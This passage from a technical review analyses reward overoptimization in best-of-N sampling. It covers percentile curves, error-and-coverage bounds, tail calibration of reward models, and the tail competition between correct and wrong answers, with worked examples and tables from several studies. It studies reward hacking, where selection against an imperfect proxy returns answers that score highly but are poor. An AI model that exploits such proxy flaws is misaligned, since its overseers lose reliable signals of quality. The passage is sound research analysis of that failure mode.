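Khalaf and colleagues study the shape of the curve by converting proxy rewards to percentiles, as Jacobson and colleagues do. The selected answer is at percentile N/(N + 1) on average, which is the 89th for 8 samples, the 98th for 64 and the 99.9th for 1,000. As N grows, the selected answers concentrate in an ever narrower range at the top. If we know the average true reward at each percentile, we can work out how true reward changes with N.

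In one example, true reward at percentile u (written as a fraction) is proportional to u^12 × (1 − u). It is highest at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the very top. With the maximum scaled to 1, a single sample has an average true reward of 0.19. The average for best-of-N peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 samples, then falls to 0.32 with 80 and 0.03 with 1,000. The peak occurs when the selected answer's average percentile is about the one where true reward is highest.

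*Whether or Where?* (2026), a paper on overoptimization in best-of-N, builds on this approach and notes that the reward model affects the result only through this percentile curve. Stretching all the scores for a prompt changes neither their order nor the selected answer, so a prompt's turnover point doesn't depend on the reward spread itself. If the story and conversion prompts had the same percentile curve, they would have the same turnover point, even though the story prompt's spread is four times as large. Schemes that respond to spread would still draw more samples for the story prompt.

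### One turning point, or more?

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that expected true reward changes direction at most once as N grows. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, which they call "reward grokking". For large N, more samples help if true reward is still rising with proxy reward at the very top of the percentile curve, and hurt if it is falling there. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) also finds four patterns, and traces them to the upper tails of the scores for correct and incorrect answers.

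The theorem is supposed to hold for any bounded true reward, but this is too broad. Suppose true reward at percentile u is

u − u^10 + 0.5 × u^100

Expected true reward then rises from 0.41 with one sample to 0.53 with three, falls to 0.31 at around 54, and rises again towards 0.50, so it has two turning points. The proof fails because it applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with N.

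The conclusion does hold if the percentile curve itself changes direction at most once. This covers the simplest case of reward hacking, in which quality improves with the score up to some percentile and then declines. The condition fails when a reward model overrates one kind of bad answer but still scores a few excellent answers higher.

### Two experiments with imperfect proxies

In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as the true reward. They then made a proxy that matched these scores except among the best 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of summaries, where they reversed the order. As N increased, true reward rose and then fell. With only the top 5% reversed, a softer selection rule did about 10% better than best-of-N from around 50 samples onwards.

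With few samples, best-of-N is lucky to find one summary from the top 5% and rarely finds more. With many samples it finds several, and because the scores within the top 5% are reversed, it chooses the worst of them. The calculated peak in true reward, measured by percentile, is at about 52 samples when the top 5% is reversed and about 12 when the top 20% is.

A fall in true reward past the turnover point doesn't have to mean that users get a bad answer. If the reversed scores stay within the top group's range, as the setup of this calculation suggests, the worst summary in the top 5% is still better than 95% of all summaries.

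The second experiment used proxies whose errors came from training. Khalaf and colleagues used a gold model, trained on human preferences, to label pairs of answers. They then trained small proxies of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 of those pairs. In half the runs, they flipped a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

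Proxies trained on less data, or on noisy labels, showed the rise and fall in true reward more clearly. Some other proxies made the answers worse from the first extra sample. In a few runs with noisy labels, true reward stayed flat or fell at first and improved only at large N. These patterns all came from the same method and prompts, so no single N is safe for every reward model. HedgeTune, the researchers' program for finding the point where true reward starts to fall, needs true rewards for a sample of answers.

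### How error and coverage limit best-of-N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take one prompt at a time and ask how far best-of-N falls short of an ideal selector. Their answer depends on two quantities:

- **The reward model's error, ε.** This is the square root of the average squared difference between proxy and true reward, over the answers the language model would normally give.
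- **The coverage number, C.** For each answer, divide the ideal selector's probability of returning it by the language model's probability of writing it, then average over the answers the ideal selector returns. If the ideal selector returns only correct answers, in their usual proportions, and the model is right 5% of the time, C is 20. A high number means that good answers are rare.

If rewards lie between 0 and R, and N is large enough compared with C, the expected shortfall is at most a constant times

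R × C × ln(R/ε) / N + ε × √N

As N grows, the first term shrinks because the samples are more likely to include a good answer, while the second term grows because stronger selection gives the reward model's errors more influence.

Best-of-N can return an answer only if it is among the N draws, so it returns any given answer at most N times as often as the language model writes it. The average squared error over selected answers is therefore at most N times the average over single draws, and taking the square root of both gives the factor of √N.

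For example, suppose that one answer in a thousand is worthless but gets the highest possible score, while the reward model scores all the others correctly and lower. The chance of drawing such an answer and returning it is 1% with 10 samples, 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000, even though the reward model's average accuracy is the same in all three cases.

Ignoring logarithms and constants, the N that minimizes the bound is proportional to (R × C/ε)^(2/3). This N rises fourfold if good answers become eight times rarer, and falls to a quarter if the reward model's error, ε, becomes eight times larger. An ideal adaptive scheme would therefore give more samples to prompts where good answers are rare and fewer to prompts where the reward model is unreliable. The schemes that use only scores have no direct measure of ε, so they can't adjust for the reward model's reliability.

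The bound requires proxy and true reward to be on the same scale with a known range, which raw Bradley–Terry scores don't provide. It also describes the worst case. Huang and colleagues construct examples in which the shortfall grows about as fast as ε√N, so no better guarantee is possible from ε and C alone. But many reward models will do better than the bound. When answers are simply right or wrong, Huang and colleagues' theory suggests that best-of-N is close to optimal if N is well chosen. However, they warn that the safe number of samples may be impossible to know in practice, especially for individual prompts.

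Their experiments show how much the outcome depends on the reward model. They drew 8,192 samples per problem and used accuracy as the true reward. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single sample for two language models, Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder problems (MATH).

| Language model and test | OpenAssistant, 1.4B | Gemma-based, 2B | Llama-based, 3B | ArmoRM, 8B |
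|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | −20.1 | +47.5 | +133.1 | +102.1 |

Accuracy ended below that of a single sample only with the smallest reward model. With some of the stronger ones, it kept rising up to 8,192 samples. A gain over a single sample doesn't rule out an earlier, higher peak, but a large N clearly harms accuracy with only some reward models. Huang and colleagues also tested a more cautious method, inference-time pessimism, which largely avoided the losses with the smallest model.

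### What an average over prompts can hide

Apart from the experiment on a single Reddit post, all of these empirical curves are averages over many prompts that share the same N, as is the percentile curve in *Whether or Where?*. An average is the right measure for someone choosing one N for all prompts. An adaptive scheme sets N for each prompt, so it matters where each prompt's own curve turns.

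An example from Gao and colleagues shows how a single prompt can depart from the average. They asked, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and recorded the answer that a small proxy scored highest at each N. With 10 samples it was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 and with 1,000 it was a confused sentence about a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 it was an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55. This is a single series of draws, so luck explains some of the movement. The example also shows that even the gold model can score a wrong answer to a riddle above the right one.

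We can infer little about individual prompts from a good fit to the average curve. Suppose gold reward on every prompt follows the formula d × (α − β × d), with α and β varying by prompt. Because d depends only on N, the average over prompts follows the same formula, with the average α and the average β. The formula could therefore fit the average perfectly even if no prompt had a turnover point near that of the average curve.

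If two prompts have α = 1, but one has β = 0.1 and the other has β = 0.4, their average has β = 0.25 and peaks at 147 samples, as in the earlier illustration. The first prompt alone peaks at about 200 billion samples, and the second at 12. Averaging can also create extra turning points. The curve with two turning points in the counterexample above is the sum of u − u^10, for which true reward peaks at three samples, and 0.5 × u^100, for which it never falls.

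These differences matter at realistic budgets. On a prompt with β = 0.25, gold reward is almost the same at 90 and 240 samples, the two ends of AdaBoN's range, because they lie on either side of the flat peak. If the prompts with β = 0.1 and β = 0.4 get 165 samples each, their gold rewards add up to 2.00. Giving 240 samples to the β = 0.1 prompt and 90 to the other raises the total to 2.14, while the opposite split lowers it to 1.85.

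## How accurate are reward models at their highest scores?

Whether a large N helps or harms depends on how true reward changes among the answers with the highest proxy rewards. Researchers use "calibrated" to describe three different properties of a reward model, and only one of them concerns those top answers.

- Pairwise calibration means that the gap between two scores matches how often people prefer one answer to the other. A gap of one point should go with a 73% preference.
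- Cross-prompt calibration means that a score has the same meaning on every prompt, so that an answer with 3 points is as good for a story as for a unit conversion.
- Tail calibration means that, for a given prompt, true reward keeps rising with proxy reward up to the very highest scores.

### Pairwise calibration can hide errors at the top

Anthropic's paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested pairwise calibration by comparing the score gap between two responses with how often the reward model agreed with people about which was better. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. The paper also reports "significant failures of robustness" when training pushed language models towards much higher scores.

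These findings are compatible because a pairwise test averages over mostly ordinary answers. In the earlier example, where one answer in a thousand is worthless but gets the highest possible score, only about 0.2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the average error in the predicted preferences is at most 0.2 percentage points. Yet best-of-N with 1,000 samples returns such an answer more than half the time. A test limited to pairs with the widest score gaps might reveal the problem, but there are few such pairs.

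Averaging can also hide opposite errors on different kinds of prompts. If two answers' scores differ by one point and people prefer the higher-scoring answer 63% of the time for stories and 83% for conversions, the average is the correct 73%. The reward model passes the test, although it exaggerates differences between stories and understates differences between conversions.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) extended the pairwise test to four answers. They used RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They turned the four scores into probabilities that each answer is correct, sorted these probabilities into ten bins, and compared the average probability in each bin with the fraction of its answers that were correct.

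Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. This link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in the last two areas a small slip can make an answer completely wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness. The printed formula divides each score by the sum of the four. This is right only if the scores have already been exponentiated, as the Bradley–Terry formula requires, and it is unclear whether they were.

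### Scores that mean different things on different prompts

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and used it to score 100 answers to each of 10 randomly chosen test prompts. For each prompt, they plotted the answers' scores against their ranks. By their definition, a perfectly calibrated model would put all the points on a straight diagonal line. On most prompts the points were far from the line, and the distance varied between prompts.

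The same score can therefore mean a top answer on one prompt and an average one on another. But this test doesn't compare scores with true quality. If the quality of stories follows a bell curve, even a reward model whose scores matched quality perfectly would deviate from the diagonal, because only evenly spread scores follow a straight line.

Balashankar and colleagues, like Jacobson and colleagues, correct for the difference by converting scores to percentiles. This can change how an adaptive scheme divides samples between prompts, but it keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't fix a reward model that ranks the top answers wrongly.

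*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to give scores a fixed meaning during training, so that developers can set a score above which an answer is good enough. It labels some training answers good, normal or bad and trains the model to place each one in the matching part of the scale. This raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1.0 points. A small gain is unsurprising, because testing which answer to a prompt is better doesn't measure whether scores are comparable across prompts. The labels are also too coarse to separate an excellent answer from a merely good one.

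*Poolwise* (2026) examines whether tests that compare answers to the same prompt predict the quality of answers selected across prompts. It also compares how reward model scores and human ratings vary within and between prompts.

### Why benchmark accuracy says little about the best of 1,000

The main measure of a reward model is ranking accuracy, or how often the model scores the better answer highest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) attributes this metric's popularity to convenience, since it requires only preference labels, not direct measurements of true reward.

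Most tests of reward model accuracy use few candidates per prompt. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses four, except in a subset called Ties, where several answers are correct. If the four were random draws from one language model, the highest-scoring one would be at the 80th percentile of that model's answers on average. With 1,000 draws, the highest-scoring answer is above the 99.93rd percentile half the time. Four random draws would include an answer that high on only about 0.3% of prompts.

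*Whether or Where?* turns this into a general limit. Suppose two reward models have the same percentile curve except in the top share δ of answers. Their average true rewards under best-of-N can then differ by at most

(range of true reward) × (1 − (1 − δ)^N)

If a reward model overrates only answers in the top 0.1% of its scores, best-of-N sampling will select one of them 0.4% of the time with 4 samples and 63% of the time with 1,000. A test at a small N can therefore miss the defect almost completely. Larger tests can miss rarer defects in the same way, so actual answer quality that rises up to 256 samples may not still be rising at 10,000.

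A benchmark with deliberately convincing wrong answers tests more of a reward model's score range than one built from random draws, but filtering can have the opposite effect. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) built a test set from GSM8K by pairing a random correct answer with the wrong answer that the reward model scored highest. Because the scores of correct and wrong answers overlapped substantially, the paper kept only pairs in which the correct answer led by at least 2 points. This filter suited the paper's purpose, but it removes the wrong answers that best-of-N is most likely to return.

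### Which errors matter most: *Chasing the Tail*

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied how the location of a reward model's errors affects training. Reinforcement learning typically maximises the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. A smaller β lets the model move further from the original to get high scores. The optimal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's proxy reward.

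Their theorem assumes that true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that it equals the answer's percentile by quality. It also assumes that the proxy rearranges these values without changing how they are distributed. The KL divergence then depends only on β, not on which errors the proxy makes. The average true reward after training is

∫ T(u) × e^(u/β) du / (β × (e^(1/β) − 1))

where T(u) is the true reward of the answer at proxy percentile u, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The exponential gives much more weight to high percentiles. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of proxy rewards has 63% of the weight and the bottom tenth has less than 0.01%.

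Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with simulated proxies that reversed the order of either the best or the worst answers and ranked the rest correctly. When the errors were among the best answers, results looked acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapsed as it grew. When a proxy ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly, results quickly approached those of a perfect reward model.

Nearly the same argument applies to best-of-N. Best-of-N gives percentile u the weight N × u^(N−1) instead of the exponential weight, and for large N the two weights almost match if β = 1/N. The theory fits best-of-N better than training in one respect, because the best-of-N weights are exact whenever no two answers have the same score, while training only approximates its ideal solution.

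Applying the best-of-N weights to proxies of this kind gives the following average true rewards.

| N | No errors | Top 10% reversed | Top half reversed | Bottom half reversed | Bottom 90% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A proxy that reverses only the top half of the true ranking and one that reverses only the bottom half both order 75% of random pairs correctly. With 1,000 samples, though, the first returns an average answer and the second returns nearly the best one. Pairwise accuracy can therefore be misleading, and so can tests with four candidates. A proxy that reverses only the top 10% picks the best of four random answers 95% of the time, compared with 34% for one that reverses only the bottom 90%, yet the second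 proxy gives better answers at 64 samples.

According to the paper, overoptimization comes mainly from errors in the "high-reward region". In the formula, however, the weight depends on proxy reward, not true reward. Reversing the order of the worst answers is harmless in the simulations because they all keep low scores. If the reward model gave one of them a top score, the error would matter a great deal despite the answer's low true reward. Ranking excellent answers correctly is therefore enough only if no poor answers score as highly.

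Mistakes among excellent answers alone do limited damage, as with the reversed summaries of Khalaf and colleagues. When the reward model ranks the top 10% of answers in reverse order, true reward is still about 0.90 with 1,000 samples. The theorem assumes that answers of equal quality always get equal scores, so it doesn't cover random error.

### Testing better and worse answers separately

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether rubrics could make a reward more accurate for good answers. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for a particular prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, a smaller model checked each answer against them, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met.

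To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared two answers and added criteria that distinguished them. For example, on a medical question it added a requirement to mention urgent imaging, which only one of two otherwise tied answers met. The researchers compared three versions of refinement, which used a "good" pair from a smaller Gemini model, "great" pairs from a stronger one, and great pairs from a varied set of models.

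One test measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's own preference on 1,000 prompts. The higher-quality pairs came from Qwen3-8B and the lower-quality pairs from its base version, which has had less training. A second test used each rubric to train the base model, then measured how often the trained model's answers to health questions beat those of Qwen3-8B.

| Rubric | Accuracy, higher-quality pairs | Accuracy, lower-quality pairs | Win rate after training, health |
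|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Four great, varied pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

Every rubric was less accurate on the higher-quality pairs, by about 20 points or more. The researchers counted ties as errors, and two good answers may often meet the same criteria, so accuracy below 50% doesn't mean that a rubric did worse than chance. Comparing great answers improved accuracy mostly on the higher-quality pairs, where it was lowest, and the trained models improved as accuracy rose. At the last step, however, accuracy on these pairs fell slightly while the win rate rose, but a difference of 1.3 points on 1,000 prompts could easily be chance.

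In longer training runs, models trained with the initial rubric or a single refined pair peaked early and then got worse, while models trained with four varied pairs declined much later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, to keep the judge's preferences the same throughout. Scores on HealthBench, a test with criteria written by experts, also rose, from 0.300 with the initial rubric to 0.351 with the varied pairs.

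These experiments show that reward models can become less accurate as answers improve, but not how far accuracy falls at the 99.9th percentile. None of them used best-of-N, and the higher-quality pairs were ordinary answers from a better model rather than the best of 1,000 answers from one model.

### Direct measurements at the top

*Whether or Where?* measured correctness at the top of the score range for actual reward models. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 school mathematics problems, and four reward models scored them. Accuracy did not fall by a statistically detectable amount as N grew to 256 in any of the eight combinations of reward model and problem set. On the competition problems, the highest-scoring 1% of answers were correct more often than the average answer, by 5.4 percentage points with Tulu-3 8B and by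 8.4 points with Skywork Qwen3-4B.

A reward model can pick better-than-average responses without being calibrated in the tail, which requires true reward to keep rising at the highest scores. With Tulu-3, accuracy peaked at around 68 samples, which corresponds to the 98.6th percentile, and was about half a point lower at 256. That difference could be due to chance, so it is unclear from the data whether accuracy had started to fall or had only levelled off.

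The same reward model clearly failed when the researchers gave it the answers without the questions. The answers it scored in the top 1% were correct less often than average, by 3.1 percentage points, and best-of-N accuracy fell by 6 points as N rose from 4 to 256. The failure disappeared when the researchers kept the usual layout and put a placeholder where the question should be. The unusual layout may therefore have contributed more to the failure than the missing question did, which fits the idea that reward models are least reliable on inputs unlike their training data.

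A second dataset covered 13 older reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four highest-scoring answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. In the other six, all on Python programming, the top four were correct less often, by 1.4 to 15.7 points. One of those six reward models had 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem.

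These six models also ranked code badly overall, ordering only 39–54% of pairs correctly, although a reward model can in principle be inaccurate at its highest scores without being less accurate on average. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit on N would help almost as well as the top-four measure did. However, the top four of 32 is a wide band, so that measure mainly reflects what happens with about 8 samples.

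Reward models' accuracy at their highest scores also depended on which language model wrote the code. With the reward model Eurus-7B, the four highest-scoring answers were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, and 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. Good results with one language model may therefore not carry over to another.

Other work examines higher scores on problems with checkable answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* uses 10,000 answers per problem and finds that correct answers have higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often vary more. In a case study of five questions, *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) finds that as N grows, a new wrong answer sometimes replaces a correct one as the highest-scoring answer.

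No published study seems to follow human judgements of quality on open-ended requests, such as the story prompt, through the top 1% of a current reward model's scores, let alone the top 0.1%. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) compares a Skywork reward model's scores with human ratings of 1,600 summaries, but only for very mild selection.

Such a study looks feasible. Generating 1,000 answers to each of 100 prompts and keeping the highest-scoring answer to each prompt would give 100 answers from roughly the top 0.1%. People would have to judge only those and a similar number of lower-scoring answers. Khalaf and colleagues generated about ten million answers for their experiment with trained proxies, but a gold model, rather than people, supplied the true rewards.

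### Why training data are thin at the top

Reward models learn from comparisons between answers, but very few of these pair two top answers. If both answers in a pair are random draws from a language model, the chance that at least one is in the top 0.1% for its prompt is about 1 in 500, and the chance that both are is 1 in a million. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 comparisons, which would include about 180 pairs with one such answer and probably none with two. Only about nine pairs would have two answers in the top 1%.

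Training pairs that compare a top answer with an ordinary one can teach the reward model that the top answer is better. To judge which of two top answers is better, the model has to generalise from comparisons between worse answers, and a pattern it learned from those, such as rewarding length, may not hold for top answers.

Human preference labels are also less informative at the highest scores, where answers tend to be closer in quality. If two answers differ by 2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, people prefer the better one 88% of the time, and about a dozen independent votes are usually enough to identify it. If they differ by 0.2 points, that figure falls to 55%, and the number of votes needed rises to roughly 800. People often disagree even on ordinary pairs, and Balashankar and colleagues cite earlier findings that human raters often agreed less than 77% of the time on helpfulness,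 harmlessness and summary quality.

Developers can get more excellent answers by using a stronger language model or by having a model rewrite its drafts, but the reward model may then learn to recognise the stronger model's style instead of the quality of its answers. Zhang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 such answers to the same number of ordinary ones did not help a Bradley–Terry reward model guide training. They note that other teams have succeeded with up to 20 million high-quality examples, but few specialised fields have that much data. Developers can also collect new comparisons as the language model improves. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the standard remedy for overoptimization in training, but say it is slow and expensive.

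## When do wrong answers fill the top of the score range?

If every answer is either right or wrong, best-of-N returns a correct answer exactly when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada build a theory on this fact in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*.

Suppose a language model solves a problem 30% of the time. About 30 of 100 samples will be correct, as will about 3,000 of 10,000. The proportion stays the same as N grows, but the highest scores among both correct and wrong answers come from increasingly rare samples. When N is large, whether the selected answer is correct therefore depends more on which group's upper tail reaches higher and less on the groups' average scores.

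With two samples, the second raises accuracy only if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. Tests of ranking accuracy measure roughly how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one.

### When both groups follow normal curves

If the scores of correct and wrong answers each follow their own normal curve, how accuracy first changes as N grows depends on the means of the two curves, while its eventual level depends on their spreads.

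| | Wrong answers have the larger spread | Correct answers have the larger spread |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers have the higher mean | Accuracy rises, then falls towards 0 | Accuracy rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers have the higher mean | Accuracy falls towards 0 | Accuracy falls, then rises towards 100% |

If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher mean wins in the end.

Even when accuracy rises towards 100%, it rises slowly. If correct and wrong answers have the same mean score and the correct answers' scores have a 20% larger spread, the failure rate falls roughly in proportion to N^−0.44, so halving it takes almost five times as many samples. With a perfect checker and a 30% chance of success per answer, two more samples would halve the failure rate.

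The combination of a higher mean for correct answers and a larger spread for wrong ones produces reward hacking. To estimate when the wrong answers catch up, Yano and colleagues use the rough expression for the highest of N normal scores, mean + spread × √(2 ln N). They ignore the fact that the two groups differ in size, which matters little when N is very large. The best correct and best wrong scores are then equal when

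μ_c + σ_c × √(2 ln N) = μ_w + σ_w × √(2 ln N)

where μ is a mean, σ is a spread, and the letters c and w stand for correct and wrong. Solving for N gives the approximate turnover point:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 × (σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the means differ by 1 point and the spreads by 0.4, n* is e^3.125, or about 23 samples. A small change in either difference changes n* a lot.

| Difference of means | Difference of spreads | n* |
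|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 23 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 259 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 268,000 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 90 |

This makes n* very hard to estimate for a single prompt. Suppose someone labels 50 correct and 50 wrong answers and finds that their scores have spreads of 1 and 1.4. The difference between the spreads has a standard error of about 0.17, and shifting the difference by that much either way gives an n* of 5 or 15,000. Yano and colleagues nevertheless base a stopping rule on n*. The rule, tail-tension early stopping, estimates the two curves from unlabelled scores.

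### The share of correct answers at the very top

An exact formula needs no normal curves. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives one as part of SPLIT, a method for planning how to divide computation between generating and checking answers. If we sort the possible scores into bins from lowest to highest, the accuracy of best-of-N is the sum, over all bins, of

(R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) × c_b

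Here R_b is the share of answers in bin b or lower, and c_b is the share of answers in bin b that are correct. R_b^N is the chance that all N answers fall in bin b or lower, so the bracketed term is the chance that the highest-scoring answer falls in bin b.

Take a reward model with three score bins:

| Bin | Share of all answers | Correct answers within the bin |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% |
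| Middle | 49% | 70% |
| Top | 1% | 20% |

A single answer is correct about half the time. Accuracy rises to 66% with six samples, because the best of six usually comes from the middle bin. It then falls to 63% with 16 samples, 46% with 64 and 20% with 1,000. With 1,000 samples, at least one almost certainly lands in the top bin, and best-of-N picks from that bin whenever it contains a sample.

As N grows, accuracy therefore approaches the share of correct answers in the highest bin the model can reach. In this example, the limit depends on only 1% of the answers, so improving the reward model on the other 99% wouldn't change it.

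The formula holds for any score distribution, as long as the samples for a prompt are independent and the system breaks ties at random. It uses the same reasoning as Khalaf and colleagues' percentile curve, with correctness as the true reward, and it also covers tied scores.

We can use it to check n*. Suppose half of the answers are correct, with a mean score of 1 and a spread of 1, and the wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1.4. The share of answers that are correct rises to 70% at a score of about 2, then falls to 48% at 4 and 22% at 5. Best-of-N accuracy peaks at about 67% with around 8 samples and is 65% at n*, which is 23 samples here. It falls to 50%, the accuracy of a single sample, at about 240 samples and is below 40% at 1,000.

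Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough crossover scale. It is neither the best number of samples nor the point where sampling becomes worse than a single draw, although they report that it matched the peak well in their own simulations. It is mainly useful for showing which quantities matter.

The share of correct answers among the top scores can differ sharply between subjects. Iyengar examined answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, scored by Weaver, a system that combines many imperfect checkers. On competition mathematics, picking the highest-scoring of 4 to 64 answers gave 86–93% accuracy, while picking at random among answers accepted by language model judges gave about 81%. On graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring answer was correct about 43% of the time, while a single judge call per answer gave 46–49%.

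The top of the score range is hard to estimate from a few samples. Iyengar used six attempts per software task to forecast the accuracy of picking the best of 16. The forecast was 2.4 percentage points too high when it used the observed score tails and 7.4 points too low when it used normal tails instead.

### What 10,000 answers per problem show

Yano and colleagues studied real scores using a public collection of answers to problems in mathematics, formal proof and programming. The collection has 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. They scored the answers with six reward models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, all ranked near the top of RewardBench 2. They measured accuracy at each N by repeatedly running best-of-N on random draws from the 10,000 answers.

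Correct answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. In 71% of all cases, correct answers had the higher mean but wrong answers had the larger spread, which is the condition for accuracy to rise and then fall. Correct answers had both the higher mean and the larger spread in 18% of cases, and wrong answers had both in 10%. In the remaining 1%, wrong answers had the higher mean and correct answers had the larger spread.

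The 71% figure is little help in predicting when the fall begins. The paper lists average means and variances for several sets of problems, and putting these into the formula for n* gives very different results. The table uses answers from Llama 3 8B.

| Reward model and problems | Means (correct, wrong) | Spreads (correct, wrong) | n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO, MATH | −2.1, −3.2 | 1.4, 2.1 | 4 |
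| RAMO, GSM8K | −2.8, −4.0 | 0.7, 1.2 | 22 |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 6.4, 2.5 | 1.5, 2.7 | 125 |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B, MATH | 8.3, 4.7 | 2.7, 3.5 | 25,000 |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B, MATH | 17, 11 | 5.9, 4.7 | None |

These values are only illustrations, since averages can hide large differences between problems. They are also sensitive to rounding. The paper rounds the variance of the wrong answers in the fourth row to 12, so the true value could be anywhere between 11.5 and 12.5. That range alone allows an n* from 5,000 to more than 200,000.

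The shape of the score distribution is another reason to doubt that the larger spread always leads to failure. In two thirds of the paper's 18 combinations of reward model and problem set, wrong answers' scores have a longer tail on the low side than on the high side. Much of their spread then comes from terrible answers whose scores are too low for them ever to be selected. For answers from an older model, Pythia 12B, the wrong answers' scores passed a statistical test for normality on only 9% of problems with Skywork Qwen3 8B and 45% with Skywork's Llama-based model. Comparing spreads therefore gives weaker evidence than comparing the highest scores directly.

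The accuracy curves are more direct evidence. For four of the reward models, the paper reports the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N with 32 and 8,192 samples, both on all problems and on those where the researchers found reward hacking.

| Reward model | All problems, N = 32 | All problems, N = 8,192 | Hacking problems, N = 32 | Hacking problems, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
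| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (RB2) | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Average accuracy was higher at 8,192 samples for every reward model, but on some problems nearly all the correct selections disappeared. If the researchers chose the hacking problems because accuracy fell there, that choice explains some of the decline. Even so, a rising average doesn't mean that more samples are safe on every prompt. With Skywork Qwen3 8B, accuracy on the hacking problems was about the same at 512 samples as at 32, and most of the fall came after 2,048.

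This also helps reconcile the results with *Whether or Where?*, which found few failures among the highest scores. That paper averaged over prompts and used at most 256 answers per prompt, so it could easily have missed failures that affect a minority of problems or appear only at larger N.

The data cover only problems with checkable answers. Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks, such as writing a story, to future work.

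### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed error

Correct and wrong answers are the simplest case, but quality usually varies by degree. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the sum of true reward and error. In their model, what a very high proxy reward implies about true reward depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

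Suppose true reward is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an answer has a proxy reward of 10. If the error is also normal with a standard deviation of 1, true reward and error are most likely both about 5, because two values of 5 are far more probable than one value of 10. Now suppose the error has the same standard deviation but follows a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom. An error of 10 is then only about 15 times rarer than an error of 5, while a true reward of 5 is about 270,000 times rarer than an average one, so the answer almost certainly has an ordinary true reward and a huge error.

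| Proxy reward | Expected true reward, normal error | Expected true reward, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |

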